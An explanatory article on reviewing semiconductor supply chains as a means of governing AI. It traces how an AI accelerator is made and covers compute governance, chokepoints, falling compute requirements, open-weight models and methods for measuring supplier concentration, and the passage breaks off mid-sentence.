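# Reviewing semiconductor supply chains as a means of governing AI

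## How an AI chip is made

Modern AI systems run on specialised chips, which pass through dozens of firms in several countries before they are ready to use. A supply-chain review is a government's study of who supplies each input to a product, where they make it, and what would happen if the supply stopped. In 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, published a similar study of chips in general, *Mapping the semiconductor value chain*. It sets out the actors and inputs in each segment of the industry and looks for bottlenecks.

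Reviewers look above all for chokepoints, which are stages of production with so few suppliers, who would take so long to replace, that whoever controls them can stop later stages or set conditions on them. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes a firm as upstream of the firms that buy its products as inputs. If no one else can supply an input, controlling it amounts to controlling everything downstream that needs it.

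Following one product from start to finish helps show where chokepoints could arise. This section follows the Rubin GPU, which the American company NVIDIA designs. NVIDIA and its suppliers brought the systems built around the GPU into full production in 2026.

### What the chip is for

Rubin is an AI accelerator, a chip built for AI calculations. Most accelerators are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which engineers first developed for video games. Gambacorta and Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, attribute the GPU's role in AI to parallel computing, its ability to perform thousands of calculations at once. People in the field call the processing power that trains and runs AI systems "compute".

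An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. In training, the accelerators process enormous amounts of data and adjust the parameters a little at a time until the model's outputs improve. In inference, which means running the model, they leave the parameters unchanged and use them to answer a request one fragment of text at a time. The same GPU can do both. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives Rubin's peak rates as 35 thousand trillion operations per second in training and 50 thousand trillion in inference, both in a low-precision number format.

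Training needs many accelerators because it requires so much arithmetic. A single Rubin GPU running continuously at its peak rate would need about ninety years to finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Ten thousand of them would need a little over three days. In practice it would take longer, because no chip keeps up its peak rate.

Running a model takes far less arithmetic per answer than training it, but one chip is often still not enough. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes. Each Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, so it takes four just to hold the model. The number of GPUs needed then grows with the number of users and the length of the answers. NVIDIA counts the long reasoning that newer models generate before they reply as a separate source of demand for compute, alongside the two phases of training.

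Chips that share one model also have to exchange intermediate results constantly, so accelerators are not much use without fast links between them. The production sequence therefore has to extend to the data centre.

### Design

NVIDIA is a fabless company, meaning it designs and sells chips but does not own the factories that make them. Its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) describes a strategy of using outside suppliers for every phase of manufacturing, from making wafers to testing the final product.

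Designers first decide what the chip must do, then plan its architecture, then test the design in simulation before manufacturing begins. Rubin has 336 billion transistors (the tiny electronic switches that do the computing), too many to place by hand. Engineers therefore use electronic design automation (EDA) software to draw the circuits, simulate them, check them for errors and prepare the physical layout. The main commercial suppliers are Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, according to Marciniak's *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026).

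Chip designers license ready-made pieces of circuitry, known as intellectual-property (IP) blocks, for common functions such as a processor core or a memory interface. Arm is the most important licensor of processor cores, and an open standard called RISC-V supports a growing alternative. A company can also design its own cores to follow Arm's architecture, so that software written for Arm runs on them unchanged. NVIDIA did this for the 88 cores in Vera, the general-purpose processor it pairs with Rubin.

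Some accelerators come from companies that do not mainly sell chips. The OECD calls a business that designs chips for its own products or services a "system firm". Google designs its own TPU accelerators, and Amazon designs its own Trainium chips. Even these firms rarely work alone. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates chip production, lists Broadcom as Google's long-standing design partner and Marvell and Alchip among Amazon's partners.

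Design needs little heavy equipment. The OECD's *Understanding the semiconductor value chain* reports, from industry figures, that design still accounts for about half of the value added in the semiconductor supply chain. Fabrication, the next stage, accounts for nearly two-thirds of the industry's capital spending.

### Fabrication

A fab is a factory that makes chips. A foundry is a company that runs fabs to make other companies' designs under contract. The foundry for Rubin is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), and NVIDIA also names Samsung of South Korea among its foundries. Samsung and Intel make chips they design themselves as well as chips for other companies.

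Fabrication starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon that a specialist supplier such as Shin-Etsu or SUMCO has sliced from a solid bar and polished smooth. For advanced chips it measures 300 millimetres across. The fab builds many copies of the chip on each wafer at once, layer upon layer, by repeating a cycle. Li (2023), in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, describes that cycle for ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines. Somewhat simplified, it goes like this:

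1. Deposition. A machine lays a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material on the wafer.
2. Coating. A second machine covers the film with photoresist, a chemical that changes when light strikes it.
3. Lithography. Ultraviolet light carries the pattern for that layer from a master plate, the reticle, while lenses or mirrors shrink the image and focus it on the resist. The finest details need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.
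4. Etching. A developer washes away the exposed resist. Gases or chemical baths then cut into the film wherever it lies bare.
5. Ion implantation. On some layers, a beam of charged atoms changes how well chosen areas of the silicon conduct electricity. This step creates the transistors.
6. Cleaning. The fab strips off the leftover resist, polishes the surface and sends the wafer round again.

A chip has dozens of layers. Li puts the whole process at thousands of steps and, in some cases, more than three months.

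Each step has its own suppliers. ASML builds the lithography machines and is the only firm that sells the EUV kind. Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron are leading makers of equipment for deposition, etching and cleaning, and KLA is known for inspection. Firms such as JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo provide photoresist, while Linde and Air Liquide provide high-purity gases. Marciniak stresses that these suppliers complement one another and cannot replace one another. Even a fab with the best lithography machine cannot make chips if it has no way to etch.

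Each copy of the chip on the wafer is a die. Some dies have defects, and the share that work is the yield. Yield matters a great deal to the fab's customers because it affects the cost of each GPU. Suppose, for illustration, that a wafer holds 60 large dies and 42 of them work, a yield of 70 per cent. Rubin uses two compute dies per GPU, so the wafer supplies 21 GPUs. Epoch AI's middle estimate for the price of a wafer in this class is $20,000, or roughly $950 per GPU. If the yield drops to 50 per cent, the same wafer supplies 15 GPUs, at over $1,300 each in wafer costs.

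The OECD's *The chip landscape* measures a fab's capacity in wafer starts per month, the maximum number of wafers it can process in a month, and notes that this figure doesn't account for yield or die size. Two fabs with the same capacity can therefore produce very different numbers of working accelerators.

### What "3 nm" means

TSMC makes Rubin on what it calls a 3-nanometre ("3 nm") process. The name identifies a process node, or generation of manufacturing technology, and no part of the chip has to measure three nanometres.

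Node names once referred to a physical measurement. In *The Node Is Nonsense*, the journalist Samuel K. Moore explains that for decades two dimensions on a chip were about equal: the length of a transistor's gate, which controls the current through it, and half the spacing between neighbouring wires. That shared figure served as the node number. The two dimensions began to diverge in the mid-1990s. Chips from the "130 nm" node had gates 70 nanometres long. When Intel introduced its "22 nm" node in 2011, the gates were 26 nanometres long, half the wire spacing was 40, and the fins (upright slivers of silicon in a newer transistor design) were 8 nanometres wide. At the "5 nm" node, the industry's own roadmap put neighbouring gates 48 nanometres apart.

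The nanometre figures in the names of chipmaking processes are much like the model names of cars, according to Philip Wong, then a research executive at TSMC. DV Hardware reported that he told a 2019 industry conference that "these numbers are just numbers". For example, NVIDIA's previous generation of accelerators, Blackwell, uses a process that TSMC markets as "4 nm" but Epoch AI places in the 5-nanometre family.

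A process label such as "3 nm" is useful for comparing processes from the same foundry, because a smaller number means a newer and usually denser process. It is much less reliable for comparing processes from different foundries. Samsung and TSMC both have a "3 nm" process, but the two may differ. Officials writing a rule about advanced chips would do better to specify a dimension or a density.

### Testing, memory and packaging

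When a wafer is complete, technicians test the dies electrically and a saw cuts them apart. Epoch AI estimates that these steps take one to four weeks for an NVIDIA GPU. The dies that pass are not yet accelerators because they have very little memory for storing a model.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) fills that gap. It is made from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, which is produced in separate fabs. The maker stacks several DRAM dies, and the stack goes right beside the processor so that the connections can be short and numerous. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron sell HBM to NVIDIA. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM, which can deliver up to 22 terabytes of data per second. Even at that speed, the GPU needs about 13 thousandths of a second to read through its memory once, and it may have to read a large part of it for every fragment of text it produces. For many tasks, memory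 speed limits how fast the GPU can work, and extra arithmetic power would sit idle.

Advanced packaging joins the processor dies and the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) into one unit. NVIDIA uses a TSMC technology called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). The packager mounts the compute dies and the HBM side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of very dense wiring, and then fixes the interposer to a substrate, the small board that carries power and signals in and out. Conventional packaging is simpler and gives a die a protective case and electrical contacts. Specialist contractors called outsourced semiconductor assembly and test (OSAT) firms do much of this conventional work.

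Packaging cannot begin until the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) arrives, so a late shipment holds up finished processor dies. A failed packaging attempt is also expensive because it can ruin both good dies and good memory. Packaging, final assembly and final testing take about eight more weeks.

Epoch AI assumes that an accelerator is sold about ten weeks after its processor wafer is completed. Together with Li's figure of about three months in the fab, this means that a blank wafer that goes in at the start of January ends up in a product around the middle of June. If a fab stopped work tomorrow, finished accelerators would therefore keep arriving for a couple of months.

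### From chip to data centre

NVIDIA combines two Rubin GPUs with one Vera processor on a board that it calls a superchip. Two superchips go into a tray, along with cooling, power and network parts, and a rack holds eighteen trays, or 72 GPUs. Special switches inside the rack let every GPU exchange data with every other at up to 3.6 terabytes per second per GPU, so software can treat all 72 as a single very large accelerator. The standard building block for a data centre is eight racks, which hold 576 GPUs.

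Contract manufacturers do most of this assembly. NVIDIA's annual report names Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet. Server makers such as Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Supermicro integrate the modules into complete systems. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes this stage as adding thousands of cheaper components around the costly chips. NVIDIA reports that the supply chain for these racks includes more than 350 factory sites in 30 countries, but that over a million rack components come together in Taiwan from 25 factory sites.

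The last step is installation in a data centre, whose operator provides the building, electricity, liquid cooling and the network that connects the racks. Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle were among the first to run Rubin racks, along with CoreWeave and Nebius, two younger companies that specialise in renting out AI hardware. Customers of these companies rent the machines over the internet, so a developer can train or run a model on chips that someone else owns in another country.

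## Why reviewing chip supply chains is proposed as a way to govern AI

A company that wants to train a leading AI model has to rely on the few firms that design, make and package accelerators. Researchers who study AI governance (the laws and institutions that could steer how people build and use AI) have proposed using this dependence to govern AI. Large numbers of chips are harder to hide than software because they fill buildings and use enormous amounts of electricity, and they can't be copied as easily.

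Proponents argue that chip supply chains offer a way to govern AI because the most capable models need huge amounts of compute, which comes from specialised chips that few firms make. A government with authority over those firms could therefore find out who is building powerful AI and affect who is able to build it. It would need to know the supply chain well to do either, and a review is meant to provide that knowledge.

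### Four properties of compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the case at length in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, starting with how much compute AI developers use. The compute used for notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010, and grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. The amount of GPU computation a dollar could buy took two years or more to double, so developers made up the difference by buying far more chips.

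The paper then names four properties that make compute easier to govern than the other things AI needs. Compute is detectable, because training frontier models takes tens of thousands of chips in one place. A cluster of 20,000 NVIDIA H100s, an accelerator two generations older than Rubin, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Satellites can spot most buildings of that kind, but they can't show what the chips inside are doing, and most large data centres mainly host ordinary computing.

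Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging the network cable. Data and algorithms are much harder to restrict, because once someone has posted a dataset or research paper online, anyone can copy it for almost nothing, and deleting the original achieves little. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

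The third property is that compute is quantifiable in a way that a research team's talent is not. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. If they know that a site has ten thousand Rubin GPUs, they can calculate that a run of 10²⁶ operations there would take at least three days.

Finally, the supply chain is concentrated, and this supports the other three properties. It is far easier to count chips when nearly all of them leave the same few factories. Sastry and colleagues rate each input to AI, and the finished model, on all four:

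| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These are the authors' judgements, and individual cells are debatable. The bottom row matters most for policy. A finished model is a file that can be stolen, and a copy can run on a small number of chips almost anywhere. The authors conclude that rules on how people use AI won't be enough for the most severe risks, and that governments also need some control over training while it still requires a large, visible site.

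### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

The same paper derives three uses from these properties. Visibility means knowing who is building advanced AI. In October 2023, for example, a US executive order required companies with very large computing clusters to tell the government where the clusters were and how much computing power they had. (The order is no longer in force.)

Allocation means changing who gets compute. A government can buy supercomputers and give time on them to researchers who could not afford it, which is the idea behind the US National AI Research Resource. It can also withhold compute, as the United States has done by restricting chip exports to China.

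A cloud company could help enforce rules by refusing to start a very large computing job until the developer hands over the results of a safety audit, and by cutting the developer off if it later breaks the rules. Sastry and colleagues also discuss building limits into the hardware. For example, chips might exchange data at full speed only with a pre-approved group of other chips, so that nobody could secretly assemble them into a giant cluster. They call such ideas highly speculative. Licensing and chip tracking are closer to existing practice.

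### Who can use a chokepoint

A concentrated supply chain gives some governments more power than others. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) offers a theory of which governments benefit. It describes the world economy as a network of nodes (firms or places) joined by ties. Some nodes become hubs with far more ties than others, because newcomers prefer to connect to nodes that already have many ties, and because large operations are often cheaper to run. Businesses create these hubs for commercial reasons, and governments then discover that they can use them.

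A state with authority over a hub can see what passes through it and can cut others off from it. Farrell and Newman call the first ability the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can watch all the others, and the second the chokepoint effect. In Sastry and colleagues' terms, the panopticon effect gives visibility, and the chokepoint effect makes some kinds of allocation and enforcement possible.

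The two effects do not always occur together. Farrell and Newman's main evidence comes from case studies of SWIFT and the internet. Through SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international payments, the United States and its allies could both collect information and shut countries out, as long as they agreed with one another. In the internet case, the United States gathered vast amounts of information from companies on its soil but had no domestic institutions for ordering them to cut off other states. A hub is therefore of limited use to a government that lacks the legal power and the institutions to direct it.

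Neither case is about chips, and the 2019 paper had only anecdotal evidence that supply chains work the same way. If they do, a review should list the suppliers and record which government can give orders to each one, and under what law. NVIDIA is American, ASML is Dutch and TSMC is Taiwanese, so no single government has direct authority over all three.

### Three aims that can conflict

A government can review its chip supply with three aims. The first is security of supply, which means not being cut off, so reviewers ask how long the country's data centres and factories could manage if a supplier stopped delivering. The second is leverage, the ability to change what others do by granting or withholding something they need, so reviewers look for inputs that foreign buyers can't get elsewhere. The third is oversight of AI development, which means knowing, and where necessary limiting, who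 trains or runs powerful AI systems, so reviewers ask whether anyone could account for every accelerator that leaves the fabs.

These aims can conflict. Suppose a single foundry in one country makes all the world's advanced AI chips, and an importing country pays for a second foundry outside that country, which then makes half of them. An earthquake or blockade at the first site would now stop half the supply instead of all of it, so the supply is clearly more secure. But anyone trying to account for new chips has to track the output of two foundries and needs the cooperation of two governments. Leverage is also weaker, because either government acting alone can deny a buyer only half the world's output.

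In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) strongly favours oversight. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards advanced AI as a possible threat to human survival, and he asks what could leave governments unable to restrain AI development later. He calls the concentrated supply chain a "governance asset" and wants governments to preserve it. At a minimum, he wants chipmaking equipment to spread only to countries that would probably accept international verification. Putting the second foundry in such a country might weaken oversight only slightly.

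Leverage and oversight can also conflict. In 2018 the United States moved to exclude the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from global supply chains. According to Farrell and Newman, the decision seems to have prompted China's government to rethink its dependence on foreign chipmakers and consider making its own chips more seriously. Sastry and colleagues expect restrictions on AI chips to prompt the same reaction. If a country managed to build a wholly separate supply chain, any tracking system that relied on the old one would not cover its accelerators.

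### Falling compute requirements

The case for reviewing chip supply chains depends on compute remaining a good way to control what AI can do, and there are serious reasons to doubt that it will. Developers keep finding better training methods and preparing better data, so they need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability.

Estimates of the speed vary widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a figure of about 3× a year, meaning that the compute needed falls to a third each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10×, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 16× to 60× by tracking the models that set a new record for the least compute used to reach each level of capability.

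The differences matter a great deal for policy. Take the run that would keep ten thousand Rubin GPUs busy for three days. At 10× a year, one GPU could train an equally capable model in the same three days after four years. At 2× that would take about thirteen years, and at 50× just over two. (The sum leaves out faster chips, which would shorten the wait, and limits on memory, which would lengthen it.)

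A rule that applies above a fixed amount of training compute would therefore miss more and more capable models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls such thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Developers can also get around them with existing training methods. Fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model for a new purpose, usually takes less than 1 per cent of the compute of the original training. Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance with 3 per cent of its compute.

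Developers can also improve a finished model's results by letting it reason for longer before it answers, which adds nothing to its training compute. Regulators could try to monitor heavy chip use at that stage instead. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that this signal would weaken too, because running a capable model also takes less computing power over time.

One reply is that regulators can change the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise it, and notes that the European Commission can already update the threshold in the EU's AI Act without a full vote in Parliament. Revisions keep the rule current, but each time the threshold is lowered, the rule covers more people.

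Sastry and colleagues give a better reply, which distinguishes absolute from relative capability. Any particular level of capability gets cheaper over time, but the most capable models of the day keep getting more expensive as long as extra compute still improves them. The firms that can afford them therefore remain few and visible. Recent spending is consistent with this. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023. These figures cover running models as well as training them, so they are only indirect evidence about training costs.

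AI capability seems to have grown along with training compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) finds that training compute has grown at nearly the same rate as the length of tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate. This doesn't prove that more compute caused the improvement. Epoch AI notes that models improved in one recent year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

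There is also evidence that efficiency gains depend on having a lot of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In small experiments of 10¹⁵ operations, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient. At thirty times that scale, it was 26 times as efficient. If the pattern holds, someone with few chips gains much less from a better method than a large laboratory does, and it will take longer before the single GPU in the example above is enough. But the study measured these gains at very small scales, extrapolated the trend by about five orders of magnitude to reach the size of real models, and left out improvements in data.

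Limiting the supply of chips would probably not stop people from discovering better AI methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that only very tight caps on compute would dramatically slow their discovery. So a small group may well invent an efficient technique but lack the hardware to benefit fully from it.

How much the efficiency objection matters therefore depends on which danger a government is worried about. Compute remains a good guide to who is building the most powerful systems. But if the government fears a specific ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, a chokepoint in the chip supply only delays when many people can train a model that has it. Estimates of that delay range from a couple of years to more than a decade.

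### Models that anyone can download

Someone who only wants to use a capable model has an even shorter wait. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. Barnett puts the leading models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but running it takes only a small cluster, and the chips for that are already in circulation.

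Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. From January to May 2026, Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months. Public tests may understate the gap somewhat. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks, but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. The lag in hacking skills was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. GLM-5.3, the top model in that ranking, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

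The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the release of a model's weights as irreversible. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users but does not undo the release.

Advocates of compute governance accept most of this and take it as a reason to act earlier. Someone has to train a model before anyone can download it, and training still needs a large site. Barnett therefore argues that restraining training is far easier than restraining use. Large-scale use also still needs many chips. A criminal can run a few copies of a model at home, but serving thousands of people at once takes a data centre.

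This reply is weakest on jurisdiction, because it works only if the government with authority over the developer, or over the developer's chips, wants to prevent the release. Chinese companies have become particularly important publishers of open-weight models, and the United States and its allies cannot order them to keep a model private. Barnett's plan requires international agreement and mutual inspection for this reason. Without an agreement, a government gets little more warning than the lag of roughly four to ten months between a new capability appearing in a closed model and becoming generally available.

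### Control of chips as a source of power

Some critics worry more that chip controls will be abused than that they will fail. Compute is becoming essential to the economy and to political life, so an authority that decides who may have it could favour its friends, silence opponents or fall under the influence of the firms it regulates. One example from Sastry and colleagues is a "compute reserve", in which governments would buy most or all of the world's cutting-edge AI chips and release them at a pace they considered safe. The researchers concede that this might give too much power to the participating states, or even to individual officials. Milder measures also carry risks. For example, a register of who is training which AI models would be an obvious target for spies.

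Some proponents would keep the controls narrow. They would exempt consumer hardware and small-scale computing, set legal limits on what regulators may ask for, allow appeals to the courts, and review the rules at least once a year. Very few people would notice such a system. By their estimate, data-centre accelerators made up less than 1 per cent of the advanced chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. Renting enough compute for a run of 10²⁶ operations cost at least $100 million in early 2024, far beyond the means of any individual or university laboratory.

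This is a reasonable answer for now, but it gets weaker as efficiency improves. If efficiency improves 10× a year, the compute for an equally capable model would cost about $100,000 after three years, even if chips got no cheaper, and many university laboratories could afford that. At 2× a year, it would still cost $12.5 million. A government worried about that level of capability would then have to leave such training runs unmonitored or extend its controls to far more people. Barnett lists some measures it might take, such as lowering the size limit for unmonitored clusters, having internet providers look for suspicious data traffic, and regularly interviewing AI researchers about their work.

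## How a supply-chain review finds and measures a chokepoint

A chip shortage during the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted production of cars, medical equipment and consumer electronics, and several governments realised how little they knew about where their chips came from. In February 2021 President Biden signed Executive Order 14017, which the Federal Register published as *America's Supply Chains* (2021). It gave the Department of Commerce 100 days to report on the risks in chipmaking and advanced packaging. Other departments had the same time to study batteries, critical minerals and medicines. The UK promised its own semiconductor review later that year.

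The US order is a useful model because it specifies what a review must contain. Officials had to list the inputs, find those with only one or two suppliers, record where the plants were and look for substitutes. They also had to judge which disruptions were likely enough to prepare for, rank the inputs by importance and recommend a response.

### Setting the aim and listing the inputs

Which suppliers look worrying depends on the aim of the review. The 2021 order was about security of supply, so it told officials to look for goods that came mainly from countries that were, or might become, "unfriendly or unstable". They also had to look for single suppliers anywhere, which would include a monopoly in a friendly country such as the Netherlands. A reviewer interested in leverage might see the same Dutch monopoly as an asset. The order does not mention AI, and its list does not cover who buys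 the finished chips. A review meant for oversight would also have to follow the supply chain downstream to the data centres.

Reviewers then list everything the product needs. *Semiconductor supply chain report and recommendations* (Ramaswamy, 2021) takes the risks that the 100-day review found and sorts them by segment, such as design, fabrication, packaging and materials. For chip designers, one of the main risks was access to a foundry. Reviewers can divide the chain much more finely. A Cambridge map, for example, has 137 elements.

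Dividing inputs into narrow categories helps because some seem ordinary until the review specifies their grade. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs US export controls, surveyed the chip industry for its *Assessment of the Status of the Microelectronics Industrial Base* (2023). Companies named 78 chemicals whose domestic supply worried them, most often sulphuric acid and isopropyl alcohol. Both are cheap and common, but chipmakers need ultra-pure grades, and the United States imports much of its supply of those grades.

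### Suppliers beyond the first tier

A company's first-tier suppliers are the firms it buys from directly. Their own suppliers are the second tier, and so on back to the mine or chemical plant. Companies tend to know much less about the deeper tiers, so a reviewer who asks only the final buyer can easily miss a chokepoint two or three steps back.

The 100-day review had little time and relied partly on what industry chose to tell it. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body for US chipmakers, submitted its views in April 2021 (SIA 2021). It represented 98 per cent of the US industry by revenue, so it was well informed, but its members also stood to receive any subsidies the review recommended. The executive order required officials to suggest ways of protecting later supply-chain studies from such conflicts of interest.

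The Bureau of Industry and Security has since collected much better data. It carried out its 2023 assessment under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to answer. The 200 or so organisations that took part made nearly all chip sales in the United States and over 60 per cent of those worldwide.

In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security asked companies that put chips into their products about mature-node chips, the older and simpler kinds found in cars and medical devices. Its *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors* covers 97 of these companies, with combined annual revenue of nearly $3 trillion. About 44 per cent could not tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese-owned foundries, 38 per cent knew that they did, and 17 per cent could say that they did not.

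The companies gave several reasons for not knowing who made their chips. A chip often has no visible mark showing its maker, and the firm that designed it may have used an outside foundry. Many companies buy through distributors. Some suppliers refuse to share details of their components because they regard them as proprietary. Even for military products that they knew or expected to contain chips made in China, companies could name the foundry in only 23 per cent of cases.

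An AI developer knows who made its accelerators. But a rack of accelerators also contains many cheaper parts, such as power regulators, and the rack's owner may know as little as a carmaker does about who made them.

Economists can get some idea of the deeper tiers without asking companies. *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain*, an OECD paper, uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry in each country buys from every other. Suppose a country's electronics industry gets 10 per cent of its inputs from country A and 40 per cent from country B, and B's suppliers get half of their own inputs from A. The direct dependence on A is 10 per cent, but including the next tier adds half of 40 per cent, for a total of 30 per cent. The method's weakness is that it measures only money, so a cheap gas barely shows up in the tables even if every fab would stop without it.

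### Where the factories are

Reviewers also need to know where each supplier makes its goods, which is often not the country where it is headquartered. US companies earn about half of the world's chip revenue, but the 2023 assessment estimated that only 12 per cent of chip fabrication and less than 2 per cent of assembly, testing and packaging happen in the United States. Evertiq's *More than 50% of US-owned IC fab capacity exists overseas* reports that 56 per cent of the capacity of US chipmakers' own fabs was abroad at the end of 2022, with the largest shares in Singapore, Taiwan and Japan.

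A Semiconductor Industry Association study published on 9 October 2026 found a similar gap one tier further back, among the firms that supply US chipmakers. *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests* (Liang and Wang, 2026) reports the study's main figures. US chipmakers spend roughly $27 billion a year on equipment and materials. Companies based in the United States, Europe and Japan receive 95 per cent of that spending, but only 68 per cent of the inputs come from factories in those three regions.

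"Those inputs" could mean everything the chipmakers buy or only the 95 per cent. If it means everything, about $18.4 billion worth comes from factories in the three regions. If it means only the 95 per cent, the figure is about $17.4 billion, plus whatever firms from elsewhere make there. Either way, roughly a third of the inputs come from factories in other places. Dependence on those places may be greater, because the 68 per cent includes goods that suppliers only assemble in the three regions, possibly from imported parts. Some of the rest comes from China. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, puts China's share of US chipmakers' equipment and materials at more than 5 per cent, which would be at least $1.35 billion a year.

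A government's powers over a company depend on whether the country hosts the company's head office or its factory. The government where the head office is located can order the company to stop serving a customer, hand over its sales records or keep its know-how at home, and such orders can affect the company's plants abroad. The government where the factory is located controls the site, so it can send in inspectors, stop shipments at the border or even seize the plant.

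If an American company builds an etching machine in Malaysia, the US government can forbid the company to sell it to a Chinese fab. But if Malaysia stops exports or a flood closes the factory, American fabs can't get the machine either, and a US order to the head office won't help them. A review concerned with leverage should focus mainly on head offices, and one concerned with security of supply should look first at factories. A review concerned with oversight should cover both, because inspectors have to visit the factory and the sales records may be at the head office.

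Whether a rule classifies chips by the foundry's owner or by its location can change the rule's effect considerably. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that 66 per cent of the surveyed companies' products, measured by revenue, contained or probably contained a chip from a Chinese-owned foundry. The figure rose to 84 per cent when the bureau included plants in China that belong to foreign firms such as TSMC, Samsung and Texas Instruments. From December 2027, US law will bar federal agencies from buying products that contain chips from certain Chinese companies. That ban does not apply to a chip that Texas Instruments makes in China, but a tariff on Chinese-made chips could.

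### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). To calculate it, reviewers take each supplier's percentage share of the market, square it and add up the results. If three suppliers have 55, 25 and 20 per cent, the sum is:

55² + 25² + 20² = 3,025 + 625 + 400 = 4,050

The index runs from near 0, for a market with many tiny suppliers, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would have the same score, about two and a half here. A market above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated under the 2023 US merger guidelines, though these were written to protect competition, not to assess the risk of losing supply.

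The score depends on whether the reviewer counts by company or by country. If the two larger suppliers in the example have all their factories in one country, and the rest of production is in one other country, the shares are 80 and 20 per cent and the index by country is 80² + 20² = 6,800. This figure is more relevant than the index by company for a reviewer worried about an earthquake or a blockade.

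The index also depends on how broadly the reviewer defines the product. China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States have nearly 90 per cent of the world's wafer-processing capacity, according to the OECD. If the five had equal shares, the index by location would be around 1,600, which looks fairly safe. But Taiwan had 92 per cent of leading-edge production in 2021, according to King & Spalding's *Semiconductor Manufacturing and Advanced Packaging*, a law firm's summary of the 100-day review. If the reviewer counts only the most advanced chips, Taiwan's share alone adds 8,464 points to the index.

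### Replacement time

A supplier with a large market share is not a chokepoint if its customers can replace it quickly. One firm might make 90 per cent of the metal brackets in server racks because it is the cheapest. If it stopped making them, other workshops could probably copy the bracket within weeks.

A supplier with a tiny share can also be hard to replace. In the mature-node survey, Chinese-owned foundries made chips worth less than 2 per cent of the US suppliers' sales. For 31 per cent of those chips, the suppliers said no other foundry was available.

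To estimate replacement time, reviewers have to find out whether anyone else makes the input, how much spare capacity those suppliers have, and how long buyers would need to test the replacement before relying on it. If nobody else makes the input, reviewers must add the time to develop it and build a plant. Counting fabs can be very misleading, because a country with dozens of them may have no substitute for the one it loses. The OECD finds that a fab designed for power chips cannot make memory or processors, and that different processes at the same node are not interchangeable.

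Reviewers can then compare how long stocks would last after a supplier stops delivering (time-to-survive) with how long it would take to replace that supplier (time-to-recover). If a country holds three months of stock and replacement takes twelve months, it faces nine months without the input.

A cut-off is often partial. Suppose the country buys from the three suppliers in the HHI example in proportion to their shares, and the largest one stops. The country still receives 45 per cent of what it needs and draws the other 55 per cent from stock. Three months' stock lasts 3 ÷ 0.55, or about five and a half months. The table shows how the result changes with the size of the stock and with the other two suppliers' ability to raise output straight away. It is based on the assumptions that full replacement takes twelve months and that the country's production falls in proportion to its supply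 of the input.

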